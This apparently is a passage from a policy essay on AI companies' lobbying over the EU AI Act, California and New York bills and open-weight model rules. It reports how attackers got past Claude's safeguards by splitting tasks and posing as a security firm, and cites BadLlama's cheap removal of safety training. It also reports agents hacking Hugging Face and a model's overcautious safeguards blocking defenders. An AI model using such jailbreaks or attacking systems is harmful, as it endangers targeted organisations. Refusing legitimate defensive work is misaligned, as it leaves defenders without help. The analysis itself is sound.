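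OpenAI's requests in Europe were much more specific. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes them using records obtained under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. That September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. It asked officials to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted to exclude uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions from the high-risk category, and to be free to update its systems for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

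The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment. It included a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions and a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models." "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had invited its comments and that it supported the Act's goal.

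These requests match the Parliament's text more closely than Google's request on open-source software did. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against heavy obligations for general-purpose systems, so it is unknown how much OpenAI itself influenced the text. The Parliament's text was only a negotiating position. The law the EU adopted in 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

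Perrigo contrasts this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. The dates weaken the contrast a little, because OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the Senate hearing. But in May 2023 Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, and then took it back. At that time he wanted licences for powerful future models and lighter duties for the products OpenAI was already selling. Someone could sincerely hold these two views, but they would also have suited OpenAI.

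Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky use. Perrigo points out that those companies are often smaller than the model's developer. Shifting the strictest duties to them would therefore have relieved large developers and burdened smaller firms, which fits both predictions.

### California's SB 1047

According to McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*, California's SB 1047 required safety and security protocols for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The version that a State Assembly committee analysed before the final amendments would have let a new Frontier Model Division change the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, and required developers to get outside audits starting in 2028. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal. The *Letter to CA state leadership from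 Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to ThePrint, which also reported letters of concern from Google and Meta. a16z campaigned against the bill as a threat to start-ups and open-source developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto it. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), some members of Congress said the bill still had substantial problems after the August amendments.

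If a16z was right that the bill would crush start-ups, then OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have protected them from new competitors. The bill would also have exposed them to audits and lawsuits, and they seem to have cared more about avoiding those than about any harm to their rivals.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote to Buffy Wicks, a leading legislator, on 23 July 2024 that it could support the bill if it were changed (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It mainly wanted to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Pre-harm enforcement lets the state act against a developer for poor precautions before anyone gets hurt. With deterrence, the developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they prove inadequate.

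Legislators then dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

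Anthropic's amendments made SB 1047 less demanding for every developer it covered, including Anthropic, which is what a company seeking freedom from regulation would want. Critics who say Anthropic weakened the bill are right to that extent. But a company that wanted only that freedom could have joined the opposition once it had its amendments. Anthropic instead gave the governor a reason to sign, though hesitantly. Amodei later described the company's position as "ambivalent", which is fair.

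The August letter also gives some support to the entry-barrier reading. It praised the bill for requiring protocols like those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had, and complained that some other companies had none. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might gain from a rule in this way. But OpenAI and Google would have had the same advantage, and they still did not support the bill.

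California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The moratorium, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws is a better test of the two predictions than SB 1047. A company that wanted to avoid regulation had strong reason to support the moratorium, while one that hoped to use state laws against its rivals had reason to oppose it.

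Most of the industry wanted the moratorium or something like it. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) notes that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent a letter of support on behalf of hundreds of businesses. a16z also wanted federal pre-emption. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The record supports Amodei's later recollection that most of the industry had been pushing for pre-emption of all state regulation.

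Anthropic opposed the moratorium. That alone fits the entry-barrier prediction as well as it fits sincere concern about AI, so the kind of state law the company wanted to keep matters.

Anthropic gave its clearest support to California's SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) before Senator Scott Wiener added the safety requirements for frontier developers. A later California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the supporters, alongside civil society groups, unions and AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. Three other business associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The analysis warned that some of these groups' positions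 might not reflect recent amendments.

The late amendments mostly reduced the bill's requirements. Legislators removed public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally, so the state's emergency office would receive only confidential summaries. They also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The analysis does not identify who asked for the disclosure changes, so nobody can fairly credit or blame a particular company for them.

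OpenAI tried to narrow the law's reach in another way. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and already had a federal agreement, so California would have required almost nothing new of it. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

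The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdens that large companies could bear more easily. A company trying to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to request that, so in this case OpenAI behaved like a company seeking freedom from regulation.

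TechCrunch reported that Meta also lobbied against SB 53, though Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, complained that the law regulated how companies develop AI and risked squeezing out start-ups. The objection about start-ups is weak because the law's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That threshold also weakens the argument that Anthropic supported the law to keep new competitors out, since the law spares most of the companies that Anthropic supposedly wanted to burden. Anthropic could still have gained a milder advantage over other large developers that disclosed less.

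The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. That month Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines could threaten smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

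Both companies now give flattering accounts of this history. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass RAISE, but left out Clark's criticism of the stricter version. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". This omission is larger, because OpenAI had lobbied against the bill while legislators were deciding what it should require.

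### Illinois and California in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they supported Illinois's SB 315. The bill requires audits only of the largest developers, so support for it fits neither prediction well. Supporting it may not have been a large concession, since both companies were already paying for some outside testing, but a company can more easily cancel an audit it arranges for itself than one the law requires.

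Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. According to Wired, the bill would have exempted frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

A company can profit from such a bill even if the bill has no effect on its rivals. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion for a disaster, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If a law removes that liability in exchange for reports that cost $1 million a year to write, the developer is $19 million a year better off. Although the bill requires reports, it works as a subsidy for this hypothetical developer. OpenAI told Wired that it favoured approaches that reduce serious harm while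 letting people and businesses use the technology. Still, one would expect a company that wants fewer legal constraints to support a shield against lawsuits.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills, which the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* summarises. Two dealt with oversight of developers. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

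All four bills had already passed the legislature and were waiting for Newsom's decision, so OpenAI's support could affect whether he signed them but not their text. As Lehane describes them, SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate assessors and auditors, and he still prefers that Congress decide when developers must use these assessors and auditors. The endorsements therefore committed OpenAI to very little. An early version of SB 813 would also have given developers certified under it a defence against some lawsuits, so the liability clauses of any auditing bill that a developer supports are worth checking.

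The table brings these positions together. "Unknown" does not mean neutral, because companies also lobby in private and through trade associations.

| Proposal and outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Sought lighter duties | Unknown | Sought lighter duties | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Raised concerns | Raised concerns | Opposed |
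| Federal moratorium, rejected in 2025 | Wanted relief from state laws | Opposed | Reportedly supported | Reportedly supported | Wanted pre-emption |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Lobbied against it, later asked for more | Supported | Unknown, but its trade association sought changes | Reportedly lobbied against it, later called it positive | Criticised |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Supported at signing | Had reservations, then supported | Unknown | Unknown | Backs a fund that campaigned against its sponsor |
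| Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Supported | Supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Illinois's SB 3444, proposed in 2026 | Reportedly supported | Reportedly opposed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, passed by the legislature in 2026 | Endorsed after passage | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not a party |

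Google, Meta and a16z acted like companies seeking freedom from regulation in nearly every case where their position on a binding rule is known. So did OpenAI until 2026, apart from Altman's call for licences. Anthropic supported binding laws more often than the others did, but usually preferred lighter versions of them. No company in the table is known to have pushed for a specific bill that would have burdened start-ups more than itself.

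### Why positions changed

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be if the United States created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's wording invited that answer, but a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman had rejected the central idea of his earlier testimony.

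When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He explained that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, guessed instead that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, according to thezvi's post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

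Microsoft's conduct supports Wildeford. Its president, Brad Smith, had also called for licensing in 2023, and at the 2025 hearing he agreed with Altman that pre-approval would slow innovation. By then, a president who wanted fewer rules had replaced one who wanted reports on large models. Microsoft and OpenAI both dropped the idea of licensing after the election, which suggests that politics was a large part of the reason.

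OpenAI's change of position is some evidence against the theory that licensing was part of a settled plan to exclude rivals. OpenAI faced more serious challengers in 2025 than in 2023, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a licence would have been more useful to it as a barrier. But the new administration was unlikely to create one, and a company that wanted a barrier might have stopped asking for that reason alone.

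OpenAI changed direction again in the summer of 2026. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urged states to copy a common core of safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. It warned them against "policy creep" and against technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI then disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Five weeks after the July statement, it asked California to go beyond the common core by having SB 53 require companies to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

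On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to rogue AI agents and to concern that AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and stronger security. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that the proposals included evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment, and that they resembled the European approach the EU had just agreed to scale back. Requiring such evaluations is close to the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous sixteen months earlier.

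The hacking gave OpenAI a sincere reason to change its mind, but the company also had selfish ones. It needed to reassure regulators and investors. It had also already adopted safeguards that it said caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it would benefit if its rivals had to adopt them too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually covered more developers, but that the protections might also be necessary.

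Kimura's condition matters because, under SB 53 as it stands, only other very large companies would have to match OpenAI's spending. Lehane also says federal rules should apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. The changes could remove OpenAI's current cost disadvantage against its largest rivals, but they would do little to hinder start-ups. The September call came before Congress had settled on a bill, so OpenAI will have to show what it means once legislators start writing one.

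Anthropic has changed its mind about when the government should act. In 2024 it wanted the government to wait until harm occurred, with few exceptions. In June 2026 it asked for mandatory outside testing of models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for the government to have the power to block models that failed. Amodei compared this to the approval of aircraft. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, changed that.

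This is the company's own account of its motives, but the 2024 letter partly supports it. In that letter, Anthropic told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. It asked for such rules less than two years later. A critic could reply that by 2026 Anthropic was also much richer and better able to afford compliance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would renew accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. The letter shows that Anthropic expected to change its position, but not which of these reasons mattered most when it did.

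### Weak rules as a defence against strong ones

Brennan and her colleagues argue that a company may support a weak rule because it makes the industry look regulated and takes pressure off legislators to pass a stronger one. In their view, this can be as harmful as having no rule. This concern is separate from the one about entry barriers.

Critics cite facial recognition as a precedent. Around 2019, as campaigners demanded that police stop using it, several technology companies moved from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's support. Critics say it relied on optional audits and consultation instead of the ban that many advocates wanted. That description understates the law, which generally requires police to get a warrant before using facial recognition for continuous surveillance, though it did let police keep using the technology.

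The argument is strongest when the weak rule comes with pre-emption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a large state will pass a law costing it $50 million a year, for an expected cost of $20 million a year. A federal law that costs it $5 million a year and overrides state laws would save it an expected $15 million a year, so it has good reason to support that law and present itself as supporting regulation. Without pre-emption, the same federal law would add $5 million a year to its costs.

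Brennan and her colleagues applied this argument to Amodei. They welcomed his opposition to the moratorium but warned that the federal transparency standard he proposed instead could replace stronger state laws. The worry was reasonable, because he had written that such a standard could supersede them. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom fits their argument even better, because a company can negotiate the terms of a federal agreement far more easily than those of a statute.

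In the states, though, weak laws have not prevented stronger ones so far. California dropped audits from SB 53, but Illinois added them to its version of the law a few months after SB 53 took effect, and Newsom later asked officials how to introduce them in California. Legislators could build on another state's law because nothing stopped them from going further. A federal law that overrides state laws would prevent that.

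Anthropic's later conduct is also hard to explain as an attempt to settle for weak rules. In June 2026 it asked for much more than Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic risks nothing by making a proposal with no immediate chance of passing. The company's position on actual federal legislation is therefore better evidence. Critics have already complained that its draft bill would override too many state laws.

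The White House accord of September 2026 is weak because nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for safety. Smaller developers did not have to promise anything, so the accord created no legal barrier to entry. But it let President Trump present self-regulation as the answer to the summer's incidents.

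Signing the accord doesn't show that a company wanted it to replace legislation. Three weeks earlier Lehane had written that voluntary standards should complement mandatory rules, and Amodei called for binding law again in November. Refusing a president's invitation would also have been awkward for any of the six. Better evidence that a signatory wanted to forestall legislation would be if it cited the accord to Congress in 2027 as a reason to reject a binding bill, or supported a federal law only if it barred states from going further.

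## How open-weight and closed developers argue their positions

A revenue exemption spares a small company the cost of complying with a rule, but it doesn't help a company that cannot comply at any price. Developers of open-weight models say they could not comply with some safety rules, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If they are right, a law could remove much of the competition that closed developers face without mentioning open models.

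### The case for publishing weights

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He made the argument more fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a Senate forum later that year.

Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate weapons and medical devices instead of motors. He wanted lawmakers to regulate AI applications rather than models, with stricter duties for products that reach more people. A company that publishes weights can accept such a rule, because whoever turns the model into a medical product has to make that product safe.

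The weakness of this approach is that people who want to make a weapon won't submit their application for approval. Ng's answer was that catastrophe is very unlikely. He put the chance of a leading AI system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity at 0.1%, the chance of other systems failing to stop it at 1%, and the chance of the first system getting the means to do so at 1%. Multiplied together, these give a chance of one in ten million over a century.

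He offered this calculation as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the guesses. If each figure were ten times higher, the result would be one in 10,000. The steps are also related, since a system able to outwit other AI systems would probably be better at getting weapons too. He gave no estimate for bioweapons, the danger most relevant to open weights, but reported that most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI.

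Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", as Futurism quoted. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he mainly feared that a handful of American and Chinese companies would end up controlling AI platforms, and with them much of what people read and learn.

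LeCun was more moderate when speaking for Meta. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told senators that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws and give businesses tools they couldn't build themselves, but that not every model "can or should be open sourced". Clement Delangue, who runs the model-hosting site Hugging Face, had told a House committee that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American interests, VentureBeat reported.

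More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It accepts that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Many signatories had money at stake, including LeCun, Ng, Mistral head Arthur Mensch, a partner at a16z and staff of Hugging Face. But Joy Buolamwini and Abeba Birhane, both critics of large AI companies, also signed, so commercial interest can't explain the whole coalition.

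The argument became urgent again in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. This open-weight model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered acting against such models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter opposing restrictions, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August.

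Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is partly about price. It says a business can run a cheap open model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. The business can also keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers without losing what it has built. On safety, the letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

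When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish their defensive work from an attack. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a CNBC interview reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders. A closed developer could fix that problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, but the teams would have to get approval before an attack began.

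### The cyberattack of 2025

LeCun repeated his charge in November 2025, this time about a specific warning. Anthropic had announced that a group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and said it had high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

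Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attack. People chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a security firm. Claude then searched the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, and collected passwords and private data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

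Anthropic also reported that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. A day after publication, the company corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second.

Some security experts doubted the rest. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that let others recognise an attack, according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler didn't believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse other users. Anthropic's account of how the attackers tricked Claude partly addresses Tentler's doubt,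 but without the traces nobody outside Anthropic could check the 80% to 90% figure. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made it much harder to argue that AI agents can't do such work, though it doesn't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it gives little support to restrictions on open models, because the attackers used a closed one. The announcement did not mention open weights or propose a law. It advised security teams to try AI for defence and developers to improve their safeguards. LeCun's claim about the purpose of the warning therefore rests on his view of Anthropic's wider motives rather than on the announcement. The incident does illustrate an advantage of closed models. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A developer could have done none of this if the attackers had been running its model on their own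 computers.

### The case for keeping weights private

Requests to a closed model go to the developer's computers, where the developer can screen and record them. The developer can also close the accounts of people who abuse the model and fix flaws for every user at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model bypasses all these controls. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. The 2023 paper *BadLlama* describes removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without much loss of ability.

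Closed models have weaknesses too. In 2025, attackers got past Claude's safeguards without changing its weights, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloads an open model. But unlike an open developer, whose published weights can't be recalled, a closed developer can usually correct a mistake after release.

Foreign governments can also use open weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized and the model outdated. By 2026, American companies were also downloading Chinese models. Keeping weights private doesn't fully prevent copying, because rivals can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation.

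The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Ng argued that it helps defenders, because once AI exposes a flaw in software, the software's owner can fix it. Amodei thinks biology may be different. He worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. So the argument for openness is much stronger for software, which people can often patch in days, than for pathogens.

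Better safeguards might narrow the difference. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information if a user supplied it in the prompt, so the method protects against only some misuse.

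### What the closed developers have asked for

Anthropic has asked for tests that could stop the release of a particular open model, but not for a general ban on open models. In a July 2026 post explaining why Anthropic hadn't signed the open-weights letter, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal."

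He proposed three measures instead: stop selling advanced chips to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought testing before release should settle both questions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly concluded that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls more than on openness.

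Such testing may treat open and closed models differently, depending on what it measures. Suppose an open model and a closed one can both explain how to make a dangerous virus, but both refuse when asked. The closed model might pass because its developer can maintain the refusal and watch for misuse. The open model would fail if the tester assumes that users will remove its safeguards. The test could be fair, because the open model would be more dangerous, and still leave the closed developer with one fewer competitor. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises the objection from Sacks and other critics that safety testing could entrench large companies. They are right that it could, but that effect alone wouldn't make the test wrong.

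OpenAI's requests have varied more. In a 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, it supported both open and closed releases, but pointed out that it had been able to cut off state-backed hackers because they were using its service. If it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models themselves. In March 2025, it proposed that countries wanting easy access to American chips should avoid some Chinese equipment and models. TechCrunch described this as a call to ban Chinese models. OpenAI told the outlet that it wasn't asking to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's and that its proposal concerned data centres.

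Lichtenberg (2026) reports that by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI supported open source within a "national framework" but had not explained how this would work. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter that weekend. The letter leaves room for action against unlawful copying of closed models, so OpenAI could sign it without giving up its complaint about distillation.

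Google signed the same weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and sells access to its larger Gemini models. By signing, it committed to opposing "premature restrictions" on open models, and in 2021 it asked the EU to keep open-source software outside the AI Act. In these statements, none of the three companies asks for a general ban on publishing weights.

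### Duties an open publisher can and cannot meet

A rule can still work like a ban on releasing weights if it requires control that a developer gives up by releasing them. Some duties in Anthropic's June 2026 framework require such control, and others don't. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the framework's main requirements, including safety documents, a risk report at least every six months, incident reports within 15 days, an independent evaluator, security for model weights, and government power to block or pull a model. The table compares how these and some other common duties apply to open-weight and closed developers.

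| Duty | Closed developer | Open publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply, and can also test it with the safeguards removed |
| Publish safety documents and risk reports | Can comply | Can comply |
| Hire an independent evaluator | Can comply | Can comply |
| Keep the weights secure | For as long as it holds them | Until it publishes them |
| Report serious incidents | Can use its own records | Must mostly rely on what others report |
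| Monitor users and block abusers | Can comply | Only on a service it runs itself |
| Withdraw or repair a released model | Can comply, unless someone has stolen the weights | Can stop offering it or publish a better version, but can't remove copies |
| Answer for modified versions | Controls most modifications | Can pay for harm but can't prevent the modification |

The duty to secure weights is the easiest to adapt to open-weight models. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. A law that required developers to prevent "unauthorised access" at all times might seem to forbid publication, even if lawmakers meant only to prevent theft.

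Monitoring is harder because a downloaded model need not send anything back to its publisher. A law could require cloud companies to watch for abuse on their computers, but a criminal could buy a computer and run the model on that instead. The publisher can provide an address for incident reports and pass on what it learns. That would satisfy a duty to report known incidents but not a duty to detect them.

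The problem is worse when a model has to be withdrawn. If an agency orders a closed developer to pull a model, the developer can cut off access the same day. An open publisher can delete its download page, and Hugging Face can remove its copy, but thousands of other copies remain. California's SB 1047 alarmed open developers because it originally required them to be able to shut a model down. Legislators amended the requirement to cover only copies the developer controlled, which made compliance possible but meant the bill could not stop a dangerous open model after release.

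Responsibility for modified versions of a model depends partly on how predictable the modification is. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for $200, the publisher should expect somebody to do it, and a court could reasonably ask whether the publisher tested for that. If another company spends $50 million teaching the model new skills, it makes more sense to hold that company responsible. A law that made the publisher liable for everything anyone did with its weights would deter almost all publication, including of mostly harmless models.

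Publishers of open-weight models can meet most of the duties that apply before release but few of those that apply afterwards. Legislators who want to keep open models legal can rely more on testing before release. But a publisher's inability to comply with a duty isn't always a good objection to it. If a model is so dangerous that only constant monitoring and the option of withdrawal make it acceptable, the publisher's inability to do either is a reason not to release it.

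### Marginal risk

The usual test of whether a model is that dangerous is its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this test into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a threat, estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and looks for evidence that open models add to the harm. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend against the added harm, and states what remains uncertain.

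Criminals could write fraudulent emails before AI, for example, and closed chatbots can write them too, so an open model should be judged by how many more people it would help criminals cheat. Email filters would catch some of the additional messages. Kapoor and his colleagues found that existing research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

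The US government applied the idea in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. Biden's order had asked the department to study open weights because they offered "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). During the consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged "great caution" about regulating publication. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning thresholds and be ready to act.

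That was a judgement about the models of 2024, and the government that made it has since left office. The test itself also has a problem, because each release changes what counts as an existing tool. If every new open model raised the chance of a successful attack by 2% compared with the one before, no single release would look important, but after twenty of them the chance would be nearly 49% higher. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

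OpenAI ran its own version of the test before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little in biology to what existing open models could do. Although OpenAI was assessing its own product, the test shows that a developer can check how an open model might be misused before releasing the weights, which can't be undone.

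Open models have since come closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using a combined index, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may have shrunk by less than the difference between them. Chinese developers contributed more to this progress than American ones. In November 2025 The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted a similar number of good laboratories in both countries but found that many American ones released smaller models under stricter licences.

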